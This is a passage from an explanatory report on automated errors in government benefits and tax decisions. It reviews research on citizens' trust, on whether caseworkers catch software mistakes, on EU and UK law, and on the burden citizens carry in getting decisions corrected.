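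Two Belgian survey experiments were much less encouraging. In *Governmental AI projects and perceived trustworthiness*, Kleizen, van Dooren and Verhoest first gave all participants the same description of three hypothetical federal AI projects. One would find damaged roads, another would pick out tax returns with a high probability of fraud, and the third would track crowds through their mobile phones to help emergency services prepare. The description ended with a warning that independent experts had raised questions about privacy and data security, and that it was not always clear how a program reached its decisions.

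Some participants then read assurances. In the first experiment, these covered legal safeguards, ethical principles and the source of the data. In the second, they covered human involvement, discrimination and secure data storage. The assurance about human involvement was that civil servants who understood AI would thoroughly evaluate the program's results before anyone took a final decision.

Almost none of this made a difference. There was slight evidence that the assurances about discrimination and data storage together had a small positive effect, but Kleizen and colleagues do not consider the result robust. People's existing attitudes predicted their answers far better. Those who worried about privacy were consistently less trusting, and those who already trusted the government were more willing to share their data with it.

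Kleizen and colleagues also drew on interviews, which suggest why assurances fail. Government officials and their private partners generally believed that a well-designed project would earn trust. Campaigning organisations instead judged projects by their general idea of how governments use AI, and past breaches of trust strongly influenced that idea. Assurances about one project's safeguards can do little to change it. If the same is true of citizens, assurances will be least effective after a scandal, when agencies most need them.

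One participant wrote that automatic processes often make people "guilty until proven innocent", and that a benefit had once stopped because the computer had swapped a date between the participant and their mother. This is a single comment, but it illustrates a problem with promising oversight to people whom a system has already let down. They have probably wondered why nobody spotted the mistake the first time.

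People with a direct connection to a project may also respond more to its safeguards than the general public does. Kleizen and colleagues suggest this as an idea for others to test. Someone waiting for a decision on her own claim has more reason to care who checks it than someone answering a survey about roads and crowds.

### What the human in the loop does

Experiments that ask about one particular decision have produced more varied results. *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Yurrita, Verma and colleagues, 2025) examined decisions about whether somebody was illegally letting a home to tourists, using a scenario based on a system that the city of Amsterdam had proposed. The researchers first interviewed 21 people who rented out their own properties, and so could have been subject to such a system, about what they would look for in whoever made the decision.

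The same three factors came up in the interviews, and a survey of 223 people then varied them. The municipality used either a fully automated system or a system combined with a human. The software either followed fixed rules or estimated probabilities, and the data were either public or not. Participants rated the ability, benevolence and integrity of whoever made the decision, and the fairness of the process.

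Participants thought that a human working with software had more ability and benevolence than software alone, and probably more integrity. Neither the type of software nor the source of the data had a clear effect of its own. The higher ratings for ability and integrity seemed to explain why participants found the process with a human fairer, while benevolence seemed to matter less.

Yurrita and colleagues also attribute the disagreement among earlier experiments to differences in the human's role. Two experiments, including one by Yurrita's own team in 2023, found no significant difference between full automation and a combination of human and software. The human supervised every decision in one of them, and only those in which the system had low confidence in the other. A third experiment, by Nagtegaal, had the human evaluate the system's output as advice, and found that a combination could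 improve people's view of the procedure for simple tasks.

This suggests that people care about what the human does. They may give an agency little credit for an official who watches a system and intervenes occasionally, and more for one who makes the decision with the system's help. Differences in wording and setting could also explain the disagreement, so this is only tentative evidence. The pattern fits the oversight test by Longoni and colleagues, in which the human overseer made the final decision. It fits the weak Belgian result fairly badly, since people in that study were assured that officials evaluate every output. People may find it hard to picture an official who checks "decisions based on AI" in general.

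A promise of human involvement can also make people more willing to use a system without improving its results. Sele and Chugunova (2022), in *Putting a Human in the Loop*, found that 66% of participants in an online experiment preferred an algorithm's recommendations to equally accurate human ones when they had to hand over the decision completely. When the process included human oversight, the share rose by 7 percentage points, but the decisions became less accurate. These participants, like caseworkers, were using recommendations. Finding out whether officials catch a system's errors in practice requires studying their work rather than public opinion.

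### Asking a person to look again

A citizen may also ask for a human review of a decision she thinks is wrong. *Algorithmic Decisions, Desire for Control, and the Preference for Human Review* (Lyons, Miller and Velloso, 2023) examines why people in this position generally prefer a human reviewer to another algorithm.

One theory is that people want control over the process because it gives them a better chance of the result they hope for, and that they think a human is easier to influence than an algorithm. In an online study, people with a greater desire for control over their lives preferred human review more strongly. Participants also valued contact with the reviewer because it let them influence the reviewer and make sure the reviewer understood their case.

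This explanation is less flattering than trust in human judgement. Somebody might think officials are careless and still ask for one, because an official can at least listen. But influence need not mean special pleading. An official could have looked at Tess's payslips, whereas an algorithm using the same payroll feed would presumably have reached the same result again.

If control is the reason, people will value a review much less when they have no contact with the reviewer. An official who re-reads the file and sends a standard letter has done a human review, but the citizen has had no chance to make her case. Henning and Langenbach cite related research by Chen and colleagues, in which a right to a hearing made automated decisions seem fairer. People also value control in private matters. AIhub's *Benefits and control influence the acceptance of automated decision-making* (2023) describes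 a Dutch study of more than 1,000 people, who were more willing to let an algorithm invest in shares if they could see its choices first.

The 2023 experiment by Yurrita's team compared explanations, human oversight and contestability (the ability to challenge a decision). Explanations improved people's sense that they had received a proper account of the decision, known as informational fairness. According to *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (2025), which appears to summarise the same experiment, contestability improved people's sense that the procedure was fair, but there was no evidence that human oversight did.

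Together with the study by Lyons and colleagues, this suggests that people want a human they can reach and argue with, and that knowing a human is somewhere in the process matters less to them. The British experiment by Wuttke and colleagues is consistent with this, since trust in government fell when people read that they might not be able to challenge AI decisions fully. But reading about a right to contest in a scenario is different from using one. Someone who has spent two months disputing a payroll figure may think worse of the procedure afterwards, even if she wins.

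### The human is not always welcome

People's preferences also depend on who the official is. In *Bureaucrat or Artificial Intelligence*, Gaozhao and Wright (2022) ran a conjoint experiment, in which participants repeatedly chose between reviewers whose features varied at random. The reviewers, either public employees or AI, would check welfare applications for eligibility and completeness. Participants also predicted how efficient, consistent and equitable each reviewer would be.

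Participants of all races generally preferred a public employee who was an African American woman with five or six years of training. African American participants who could not have a reviewer of their own race had no clear preference between other officials and AI. Participants expected AI to be more efficient than officials but less able to apply equity.

The reviewers were doing a first check of decisions that nobody had contested, so the results may differ for an appeal. Still, they suggest that involving a person doesn't always have the same effect. Gaozhao and Wright also cite policing research by Miller and Keiser, in which communities with a history of poor relations with the police preferred simple automation. After a scandal such as the one over Dutch childcare benefits, families who had experienced officials as hostile might reasonably prefer automation to a caseworker from the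 same office. A reviewer from outside the agency could help them more than a personal call from inside it.

People's opinion of the government can also affect whether they want to deal with a person. *Trusting Humans or Bots* (2025) reports a scenario experiment with 318 Chinese citizens who judged an online government service provided by either a human agent or a chatbot. They saw the chatbot as riskier and were less willing to use the service when a chatbot provided it. Trust in government reduced perceived risk more when the agent was human. So a human agent may let an agency benefit more from citizens' trust in government, but only if they already have some. The paper also cites work by Castelo suggesting that people who perceive more corruption in government may prefer AI, to avoid a bad experience with officials.

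The Chinese experiment is only indirect evidence about citizens whom a chatbot has failed, because it compared the two kinds of agent and did not test a handover to an official after a chatbot's wrong answer. Such a handover would change both the answer and who gives it. A citizen might trust the service more afterwards because she got the right answer or because she dealt with a person, and an agency would want to know which before assigning staff to answer calls.

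The preference for human staff already affects whether people contact government. The Chinese researchers cite an estimate that chatbots can reduce people's willingness to contact government institutions by up to 18.1% compared with human staff, and a finding that many people would rather queue than use a chatbot. If this is right, some people with a wrong decision will never report it to a chatbot, so a handover to staff that only begins inside the chat would miss them.

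### Judging the person in the middle

Human intermediaries can lose trust as well as restore it. Kim and colleagues tested this with a simulation of academic advising, in which 157 online participants each played a student planning a semester and viewed the exchange as screenshots and messages. Participants could not check the adviser's guidance themselves, and neither can most people who ask a caseworker about a benefit calculation.

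For half of the groups, the student chose courses that met the requirements. For the other half, the student picked an invalid course and the adviser did not notice at first. In one version, the adviser worked alone and found the mistake by consulting a rule book. In another, she asked an AI assistant to check the schedule. In a third, the AI monitored the conversation and flagged the problem automatically. Every student ended up with a correct schedule.

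Participants then rated how likely they were to use the adviser again, from 1 to 7.

| Arrangement | No mistake | Mistake, later corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser alone | 6.36 | 4.39 |
| Adviser asks AI to check | 6.10 | 4.89 |
| AI checks automatically | 5.93 | 5.32 |

The mistake clearly reduced trust in the adviser even though she or the AI had corrected it. For the adviser who worked alone, overall trust was 63.9 out of 100 with a mistake and 84.6 without one. Trust appeared to fall less when AI was involved, but the differences between the arrangements were not statistically significant. Each group had only 22 to 29 people, so the experiment could have been too small to detect a modest benefit.

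Participants did not trust the AI any more for catching the mistake. Kim and colleagues suggest that participants may have seen the check as a routine procedure that showed no particular judgement, and that they had little to judge the AI by, since it was never wrong and gave no reasons. The researchers also suggest that participants may have held the person in front of them responsible. This last reason is an inference, because they asked about trust, not responsibility, but it fits the American experiment by Ozer and colleagues, in which people blamed the judge whether or not he had followed an algorithm.

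Participants who saw the adviser overlook a course requirement rated her expertise lower. They also rated her integrity and benevolence lower, though by smaller amounts. A lapse in competence can therefore make a person seem somewhat less honest and caring. Citizens might judge a caseworker who passes on a wrong figure in the same way.

In a benefits office the roles would usually be reversed, with the software making the mistake and a caseworker finding it. It is hard to say whether she would earn more credit than the AI did. Participants could see the AI as a tool, whereas a caseworker who spends an hour on a claimant's payslips has visibly made an effort, which people seem to value. But if she had earlier assured the claimant that the figure was correct, she would be in the adviser's position and might lose trust for that assurance, even though she corrected the payment.

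The experiment also can't show how much the correction helped, because no version left the mistake uncorrected. The adviser who found her own mistake lost the most trust on average, but she might have lost far more if the student had enrolled in the wrong course. A claimant who is less willing to go back to the same caseworker may put off reporting the next error.

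## Can caseworkers actually correct the system's errors?

An explanation or a review helps a claimant only if the official she reaches can change the result. Officials can sometimes correct the system's errors. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a faulty program showed child-welfare staff the wrong risk scores, and they overrode many of them. But those staff could look up the records themselves and knew how to interpret them. An agency can give officials the final say without giving them that access or skill.

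### The steps in a correction

If Tess gets through to a caseworker about the month when her employer reported double pay, he has to notice that the wage figure is wrong, or believe her when she tells him. He has to see which figure the software used and have something to check it against, such as her payslips. He needs the authority to set the figure aside, and enough time to do the work while other claimants wait. Somebody also has to correct the record at HMRC, or the wrong figure may turn up again in another calculation.

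An error survives if any of these steps fails. Suppose, for illustration, that caseworkers complete each of the five steps in 80% of the cases that reach it. They would correct about a third of the errors (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33), and perfecting one step would raise that to only 41%. If officials had the authority to override the software in one case out of ten, they could correct at most 10% of its errors, however well they spotted them.

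The steps fail for ordinary reasons. A wrong wage looks the same on screen as a correct one. Officials may see a risk score without the information behind it. Staff may not use a power they have, as when the DWP would not consider a claimant's payslips. Managers may set targets that leave no time for checking. The faulty record often belongs to another department.

An official's authority also depends on the system's design. Some systems only prepare information for an official, and some suggest a decision that she must approve or reject. Others carry out their decisions unless an official steps in, or decide with no official involved. *Automated Decision-Making and the Transformation of Bureaucratic Discretion* (Putri and Syahrina, 2026) uses this scale to review 21 empirical studies. It found that officials lost the most discretion in employment services, where the work is highly standardised,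 while welfare offices and courts kept more human involvement. The evidence for this comparison is thin, because 13 of the studies covered welfare and public health and only one covered courts. Officials can also stay involved without catching many errors.

Even an official with wide discretion can't change the code. Dedyaev (2026) points out in *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* that officials could always relax a rule for one person, but relaxing a rule inside the software means redesigning the system.

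### Call workers who saw the wrong score

The best field evidence on whether officials notice errors comes from *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020), which studied Allegheny County's hotline for reports of child abuse and neglect. Call workers there decide which reports the county will investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a program that scores each report from 1 to 20, using the family's administrative records. If the program rated the risk of the child's removal from home at 18 or more, a worker needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

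A fault in the program made some database queries return zero instead of the true value, so a family's history with child-welfare services could drop out of the calculation. Most of the wrong scores were close to the correct ones, but some were far off. The researchers later calculated the correct score for each report and compared the original and corrected scores with the workers' decisions, leaving out reports the county was legally required to investigate.

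Call workers paid attention to the program. Among reports that belonged in the top category, the share they sent for investigation rose from 58% before August 2016 to 71% afterwards. But their decisions followed the score the program should have shown more closely than the score on the screen. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they sent on almost 60% of those whose score was too low and about 30% of the rest. After visiting the families, social workers accepted more than half of the first group for services and 15% of the second. The call workers had evidently picked out families who needed help.

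They were less successful at correcting scores that were too high. They sent on for investigation 57% of the reports that the program had wrongly put in the top category, compared with 66% of all the reports it showed there. What the caller had said may have justified some of those investigations. Still, the errors that workers caught less often resemble the typical complaint in welfare and tax, where the agency wrongly suspects somebody.

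The "right" score in this study is only the one the model would have produced from correct data. The workers made up for faulty inputs, but the study can't show whether they would also have caught the model's misjudgements about families with accurate records.

De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest several reasons for the good result, though they could not test them. Workers heard the call and had time to check the original records, which were correct even when the program's copy was not. They had also learned the job before the program existed, so they knew how to read a family's history without a score. De-Arteaga and colleagues wonder whether staff who start after a program arrives will do as well. This should concern any agency that has used software for ten years, because most of its caseworkers may never have made the decision unaided.

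Each override protected one child or one family, but the faulty queries went on producing wrong scores until somebody found them. Workers saw only the score, not the inputs behind it. The researchers think staff might have discovered the fault if the program had displayed those inputs, but they also see a risk that workers would have trusted the displayed values and stopped opening the records.

### Do officials defer to the software?

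Automation bias is the tendency to follow a computer's output despite evidence that it is wrong. Researchers have documented it among pilots and medical staff, and many critics expect it in government offices. *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision-Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2022) reports three Dutch experiments that tested for it.

Participants played members of a school board that had to dismiss one of three new teachers. For each teacher, they saw a short written evaluation by a personnel officer and a score from 1 to 10 predicting future performance, which they were told was 95% accurate. Half read that an algorithm had produced the score, and half read that consultants had. The score and the evaluation always conflicted, because the teacher with the lowest score never had the worst evaluation. The first two experiments used members of the public, who can sit on Dutch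 school boards, and the third used civil servants. The table shows how many participants followed the score and dismissed the lowest-scoring teacher.

| Participants | Score from an algorithm | Score from consultants |
|---|---|---|
| 605 citizens | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| 904 citizens | 10.8% | 9.5% |
| 1,345 civil servants | 4.8% | 8.6% |

Most people in every group followed the written evaluation. The differences among citizens were small and could easily be due to chance. The civil servants were significantly less likely to follow the algorithm than the consultants.

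This is good evidence that people don't automatically defer to software, but weaker evidence that they would catch an error in an ordinary office, because the experiment made the error easy to catch. The conflicting evaluation appeared next to the score in the same table, whereas a caseworker with a wrong payroll figure usually has to look for the evidence against it. Participants also had no queue of other cases, and nobody would ask them to justify ignoring the score.

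Alon-Barkat and Busuioc also tested for selective adherence, the tendency to follow advice when it fits a stereotype about the person concerned. In the second and third experiments, the teacher with the lowest score had either a Dutch or a Moroccan surname. Citizens of Dutch descent dismissed her in 8.6% of cases when she had a Dutch name and 12.3% when she had a Moroccan one. The evidence for this difference is fairly weak, because it is significant at the usual threshold only on a one-sided test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction, and it shrinks when the researchers exclude people who misread the task. The bias was no stronger when participants thought an algorithm had produced the score than when they thought consultants had. If anything, most of the gap came from the consultant group.

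Civil servants did the reverse and dismissed the teacher less often when she had a Moroccan name (5.0% against 8.3%). They answered in February 2021, weeks after the Dutch government resigned over the childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority's algorithm used nationality to select families for checks. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the scandal had made officials alert to discrimination, at least for a while. The officials may also have wanted to look unprejudiced in a survey from a panel linked to the government.

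### Advice that confirms a hunch

Police officers seem to judge a system partly by whether it agrees with them. In an experiment reported in *Just like I thought* (Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen), 124 Dutch officers read about a burglary, a cash machine robbery and a stabbing. In each case they chose between two places to intercept the suspects, one of which a mock AI system recommended. Earlier interviews had established which place experienced officers would choose, such as the one by the motorway after the cash machine robbery.

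The table gives the officers' average trust in the recommendation, on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Recommendation | Without an explanation | With an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Against officers' usual judgement | 4.73 | 4.98 |
| In line with it | 5.26 | 5.25 |

Officers trusted a recommendation more if it matched their professional judgement, and those who trusted it more were more likely to follow it. A short explanation of the system's reasoning made no significant difference, although the sample was too small to rule out a modest effect.

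This experiment doesn't measure how well officers correct errors, because none of its recommendations was right or wrong. It does suggest that officers will leave errors alone when they agree with the software, since only disagreement gives them a reason to look again. That works well if officials' instincts are sound, as they seem to have been in Allegheny County, but badly if they suspect the same innocent people as the software. In the childcare benefits scandal, Dutch tax staff checked the flagged applications by hand, and the data protection authority found that both the automated selection and the staff's own investigations were discriminatory.

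Explanations may therefore help caseworkers less than they helped the people who read Henning and Langenbach's refusal letters. A caseworker needs to know whether the stated reason is true, and she can't judge that from a fluent sentence about motorways. The raw data and the date of its last update would probably help her more.

### The Avola system

A Dutch municipality uses a program called Avola to help caseworkers decide who is eligible for welfare benefits. Avola is a rule engine that applies the written law as coded rules and does not learn from past cases. The municipality lists it as high risk in its public algorithm register. According to the register, Avola makes no decisions itself and the caseworker has the final say.

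de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026), in *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, examined how that arrangement could break down. They used a method from industrial safety that engineers developed for fields such as aviation. It starts from a loss, such as the wrongful refusal of a benefit, and works back through the controls that should have prevented it. Eight people took part in interviews and workshops: four municipal staff who manage algorithms, two from the municipal ombudsman and two from civil society organisations. None was a caseworker, so the results are plausible ways for the system to fail, and nobody observed these failures happening.

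Avola draws on government databases, and an ombudsman's employee pointed out that a citizen's record there might be out of date, perhaps because she had not reported a change or because of a technical fault. Avola would then apply the law correctly to outdated information and find her ineligible. The caseworker might have little reason to doubt the result, because he thinks of Avola as a program that just implements the law.

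One of the civil society participants suggested that a caseworker who doubts Avola's recommendation might be short of time and might have to write a report justifying a departure from it. Quality assurance staff would then check the caseworker's reasons. Accepting the recommendation requires no such report. The rule is understandable, since the municipality wants to prevent favouritism and careless decisions, but it makes agreeing with the software easier, even when the software is wrong. A municipality could reduce the imbalance by also asking for a sentence of reasons in a random sample of cases where caseworkers accept the recommendation.

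The citizen can complain, but her complaint goes to the caseworker responsible for her case. He may correct her award, but it is doubtful that anyone then looks for the same error in other cases. De Troya and colleagues read the municipality's fundamental rights assessment of Avola. Asked there how the municipality measured errors, staff had written that they were "so marginal that no number can be attached" to them. Without a count, nobody can tell whether several complaints come from separate mistakes or one faulty rule. The supplier received incident reports, but the participants could not tell whether these described citizens' cases or only technical faults.

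De Troya and colleagues found no evidence that Avola had violated anyone's rights, and they credit the municipality with opening its files. They describe the register's emphasis on the caseworker as a "comforting but shaky reassurance". A citizen who reads the entry learns that the caseworker has the final say, but not how long caseworkers have for each case, what they can see or how often they disagree with Avola.

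The last step, repairing linked records, is also the hardest for this caseworker. If the outdated information came from a national database, he can't change it himself. He can decide her case on the correct facts, but other offices that use the database may repeat the mistake.

### What the law requires in late 2026

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that EU or national law authorises. Public agencies usually rely on the last exception, which requires the authorising law to contain suitable safeguards. For contracts and consent, Article 22 itself guarantees human intervention, a chance to give one's own view and a right to contest the decision.

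The word "solely" seems to let an agency escape the rule by adding an official's signature. The EU's Court of Justice made that harder in December 2023, in a case about the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA. It held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the lender who receives it "draws strongly" on it. The case concerned credit, but a benefits office whose staff nearly always follow the software could face the same argument. In February 2025, in a case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the Court ruled that people are entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. A mathematical formula is not enough, but the Court suggested that explaining how different data would have changed the result might be.

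The EU's AI Act adds duties for systems it classifies as high risk, including those public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse the output. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. These duties cover several steps in a correction, but neither article mentions how much time an overseer should have for each case.

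Most of this is not yet in force. An amending law, the Omnibus, took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The earlier date applies to uses such as benefit eligibility, and the later one to AI built into regulated products. Article 86 gives a person affected by a decision based on a high-risk system the right to a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. It is not one of the articles on high-risk duties, but it depends on the high-risk category, so it is unclear how far people can use it before December 2027.

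The Act may not cover Avola, because software that only executes rules written by people doesn't count as AI under the Act's recitals. The same reading would exclude the Universal Credit calculation. Many of the systems citizens deal with would then fall under the GDPR or ordinary administrative law, whatever a local register calls them.

Britain used to prohibit solely automated decisions with significant effects, with exceptions like those in the GDPR. Since the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* came into force, organisations may generally make such decisions if they provide the Act's safeguards, including human intervention. Tighter limits still apply to sensitive data, such as the health records used in disability benefit decisions. The change makes the official who answers the complaint more important, because the law now relies more on correcting decisions afterwards than on preventing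 them.

The GDPR, which British law largely copies on this point, also gives people the right to have inaccurate data about them corrected. The organisation must then tell everyone it has disclosed the data to about the correction, unless that is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. This right is separate from the right to human intervention, and a claimant who wins her case may not know that she should also use it.

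### Can oversight make a bad system acceptable?

Ben Green's *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022) surveys 41 such policies. Green argues that people are mostly unable to do what these policies ask, and that the policies do harm by making flawed systems look safe. As Dedyaev summarises it, the reviewer may end up legitimising the output instead of correcting it. Green wants agencies to show that a proposed form of oversight works, and to submit their evidence to public review, before they adopt an algorithm.

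Simple arithmetic supports part of his case. Suppose a system makes 100 yes-or-no decisions and gets 90 right. A caseworker checks them all and overrides six of the ten wrong decisions and nine of the 90 right ones. Four of the original errors remain and she has added nine, so the total rises from 10 to 13. To reduce errors in a system this accurate, the share of wrong decisions she corrects must be more than nine times the share of right decisions she spoils. *Human oversight of AI*, an essay in the psychology magazine In-Mind, reports that in practice people and AI together rarely do better than the AI alone.

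The main evidence against Green's argument comes from the Allegheny call workers. They changed their decisions when the program was wrong, and the families they picked out were more likely to need services. They could do this because they had information that the program lacked, including what the caller had just told them. A caseworker who sees only the software's summary of a case lacks that information and would be guessing when overriding the software.

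How much an official's checking helps also depends on which cases reach her. If most of a system's flags are wrong, as they were in HMRC's travel-data enquiries, a checker reduces errors even if she makes many mistakes herself. Checking probably helps with complaints too, because people who know their own wages tend to complain when a decision gets them wrong. An official may therefore correct more errors per hour by reviewing contested cases than by spreading her time over every output. This doesn't help people who don't complain, and they may be the ones who have most trouble dealing with the agency.

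Green's critics and supporters could agree on much of this. The Allegheny result shows that oversight can work under good conditions, and he objects to laws that rely on such conditions without any check that they exist. De Troya and colleagues found a case in between. The municipality had registered the system, assessed the risks and given caseworkers the final say, but had no figures showing whether any of these measures caught errors.

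Withdrawing a bad system is far harder than overriding one of its decisions. Dedyaev gives the example of MiDAS, the Michigan program that falsely accused tens of thousands of people of unemployment fraud. It began with a single administrative decision, but reversing it took nine years and a $20 million settlement. Dedyaev argues that agencies drift towards control because they can count recovered money and detected fraud, while the harm they prevent is hard to measure. He bases this on only six American cases, but it would help explain why a fraud system's errors can persist even when staff see them, because an agency that counts recovered money but not wrongful accusations will think the system is doing well.

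### When people learn that the check was nominal

When a promise of human involvement reassures people, it is partly because they expect the official to be able to explain the result and answer for a mistake, according to In-Mind. Even a purely symbolic role can make the process feel more familiar. The agency can therefore gain trust from the official's presence even if the official can't explain results or answer for mistakes, and citizens usually can't find this out until something goes wrong.

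Tess might forgive a caseworker who had overlooked a wrong figure, because anyone can miss something. It would be harder to forgive if she learned that he could never see the figure, or that his manager expected him to approve 60 cases an hour. The agency would have told her that a person had checked her claim when nobody really had. That looks like an integrity violation, which is harder to repair with an apology than a mistake is. She would also have reason to doubt the agency's next assurance of human oversight.

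Nobody seems to have tested directly how people's trust changes when they are promised a human check and then learn that it was not a real check. The closest evidence comes from the civil servants in the teacher experiment, who were surveyed just after the childcare benefits scandal. They followed the algorithm about half as often as the consultants. Among the 498 who had not known that public bodies used algorithms, the gap was much smaller and could be chance. This suggests hearing about the scandal had made the others less willing to follow algorithms. It can't show whether they, or the parents affected, also lost confidence in the staff who had checked the files.

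Caseworkers may suffer too. If the public blames them as readily as people blamed the judge in Ozer and colleagues' experiment, they will be held responsible for errors they had no real means of correcting. They may also have to ask claimants to trust the office again.

An agency can avoid much of this by testing whether its check works before advertising it. It can start by counting the outputs that staff change, although a low number could mean either an accurate system or inattentive staff. To tell these apart, the agency needs experienced officials to decide a random sample of approved cases again from the original documents, without seeing the software's answer. If they re-examine 300 cases and find no errors, the true error rate is probably below 1%. If they find 15, caseworkers have been approving mistakes in about one case in 20, and the agency can start by correcting those 15.

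## Who else helps citizens after a wrong decision, and what does correction cost them?

Caseworkers can correct only the errors that reach them. The people affected first have to notice the mistake, find the right office, prove their case and wait, and some give up or never start. Relatives, advisers, lawyers and journalists take on part of this work, and they can do things a caseworker can't, such as taking the agency to court. Interviews suggest that they get decisions changed, but it is much less clear that their help restores trust in the agency.

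### From the letter to the corrected record

Getting an error corrected is itself an administrative burden. In *Administrative errors and the burden of correction and consequence*, Widlak and Peeters (2020) separate the burden of correcting an error from the burden of its consequences, such as going without a benefit. They see a particular problem where agencies share data, because one mistake can then appear in several places.

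Suppose a mother in Belfast flew to Spain and came home through Dublin. In September 2025 HMRC might have suspended her Child Benefit and written to her for proof that she lived in the UK. The National Audit Office found that people who had travelled to European Economic Area countries, such as Spain, received a 14-page letter with more than 70 questions, while others received a six-page letter. HMRC needed the extra answers to establish some people's rights under the Brexit withdrawal agreement, but it sent the longer letter to everyone who had travelled to those countries, whatever their nationality. It had not asked its customer service specialists to help design the letter.

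She would then have had to find evidence and wait for a reply. Of the families who proved eligible, about 24% still had an open enquiry in mid-November and 7% still did at the end of December, at least two months after HMRC opened it. Two months of Child Benefit for two children is worth about £390 at 2026-27 rates. A critic quoted in The Detail's *Calls for inquiry as faulty Home Office data leaves thousands* warned that even a short suspension could mean missed rent, debt or a trip to a food bank.

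HMRC could restore her payments without anyone adding the missing journey to the Home Office's records, so the same gap could have made her look absent again. In its second round of enquiries, HMRC left out people in Northern Ireland who travel to Ireland. This exclusion protects her better than correcting her own file would.

HMRC had expected a small burden on eligible families and thought this better than asking all claimants to reconfirm their eligibility periodically. This reasoning has some merit, since 6.9 million families receive the benefit and HMRC opened fewer than 24,000 enquiries. But the families under enquiry had to prove their eligibility while their payments were stopped, and the effort was small only for people with the right papers and time to phone.

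Two interview studies add evidence on the other costs. For *AI Trust Reshaping Administrative Burdens*, Jo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) interviewed ten Americans whose applications for food benefits had been unsuccessful at least once. For *Understanding Contestability on the Margins*, Karusala, Upadhyay and colleagues (2024) interviewed people seeking affordable housing around Boston and land deeds near Chennai in India, along with their helpers and the officials who dealt with them. No algorithm made the decisions in Boston or Chennai, but contesting them took much the same work as contesting automated ones. The table combines these accounts with the British cases.

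| Step | Learning | Paperwork and time | Psychological cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the letter | What the decision rests on and how to appeal | Long forms, short deadlines | Shock, feeling accused |
| Reaching an official | Which office holds the wrong record | Hours on hold, travel, lost wages | Shame, fear of causing trouble |
| Proving the error | What counts as evidence | Payslips, leases, copies, repeat requests | Facing a suspicious official |
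| Waiting | Whether silence means refusal | Follow-up calls and visits | Worry about rent and food |
| Correcting the record | Who else holds the wrong data | Further requests, monthly checks | Doubt that the correction will last |

Holler, in *Administrative burden in citizen–state encounters*, treats waiting as a trigger of burden for citizens in its own right, along with communication breakdowns and administrative errors.

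### Who never reaches a human

Some people drop out because nobody answers the phone. Americans who apply for food benefits normally need an interview. *Holmes v. Knodell*, a lawsuit against Missouri's Department of Social Services, concerned applicants who couldn't get through by phone. According to *Due Process on Hold* (2026), the department had 200 to 300 staff for interviews and other calls, but estimated that it needed 400 for interviews alone to answer 80% of calls within two minutes. The department rejected people for missing interviews they had been unable to get, regardless of the merits of their applications. No rule required staff to refuse eligible people, so a lawyer could not have found the problem by reading only the rules.

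Deadlines exclude others. Applicants for housing around Boston generally had ten days to reply to the authority. One woman who had checked on her application regularly for about a decade discovered that her name was no longer on the list, and staff told her to reapply. The authority sent its letters by certified mail, which the recipient has to sign for, but a manager there wondered whether people received them at all. One employee waited a few extra days before sending a refusal to a homeless shelter, where people don't check their mail regularly, but she could do this only because she knew the address was a shelter.

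Fear also keeps people from approaching officials. Women in a village near Chennai told Karusala and colleagues that, unlike people who had studied, they couldn't "speak well or courageously" to officials. Villagers also had reason to worry about retaliation. Residents of one village said a local leader had moved them down the housing list because they hadn't supported him in an election.

Other people don't know they have anything to contest. Jo and colleagues cite research in which about half of the people eligible for American food benefits wrongly believed they were not. A wrong refusal would confirm what they already thought. Ranchordas (2024) argues that as services move online, citizens lose sight of administrative law and may not contest decisions that go against them. The University of Helsinki's *Empowering Citizens* adds that people may hesitate to complain about a tax decision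 if they assume that computers get it right, so errors that complaints would have revealed stay hidden. Neither source measures these effects, but both arguments fit the interviews.

Appeal results don't show how many wrongly refused people never appeal. Suppose an agency wrongly refuses 1,000 people, 100 of them appeal and 70 win. The success rate is 70%, but 930 people still have the wrong decision. If an advice centre then persuades 200 more to appeal, some with weak evidence, and 180 of the 300 win, the success rate falls to 60% even though the number of corrected decisions rises from 70 to 180. An agency that looked only at the success rate would think the advice centre had made things worse.

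HMRC's enquiries come closer to a full count because HMRC had to settle nearly every case, whether or not the family complained. But its procedure was to end payments to people who didn't reply, so the cases it confirmed as ineligible may include eligible parents who never saw the letter or gave up on replying.

A rough comparison from the enquiries also suggests that redress reaches more people when it is automatic than when they have to claim it. Once HMRC checked payroll records itself, it automatically restored payments to around 40% of the eligible families by mid-November. Compensation went to people who could show financial loss or distress. By April 2026 it had reached only about one in 280 of the families HMRC eventually found eligible, and the average payment was £63. Many of the others may have lost too little to bother, but some probably didn't know they could claim or couldn't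 face another form.

### What outsiders can do that a caseworker cannot

Relatives and friends can help because they know the person. A case manager in Boston who helps people apply for housing said she sometimes relied on a client's friend who understood the situation better than the client did and could explain why an appeal was worth making. The client has less reason to believe the same explanation from an official at the office that refused the application.

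Advisers and charity workers know the rules and can keep pursuing a case for months. Officials near Chennai sometimes claimed that they had never received an application for a land deed, so coordinators from a local charity kept a copy and asked the official to sign and date it at each follow-up visit. If he still did nothing, they could use India's right to information law to find out where the application was. In Boston, a case manager noticed that staff were asking a client for information that the state's regulations didn't require. Staff might otherwise have refused an undocumented immigrant who couldn't produce it.

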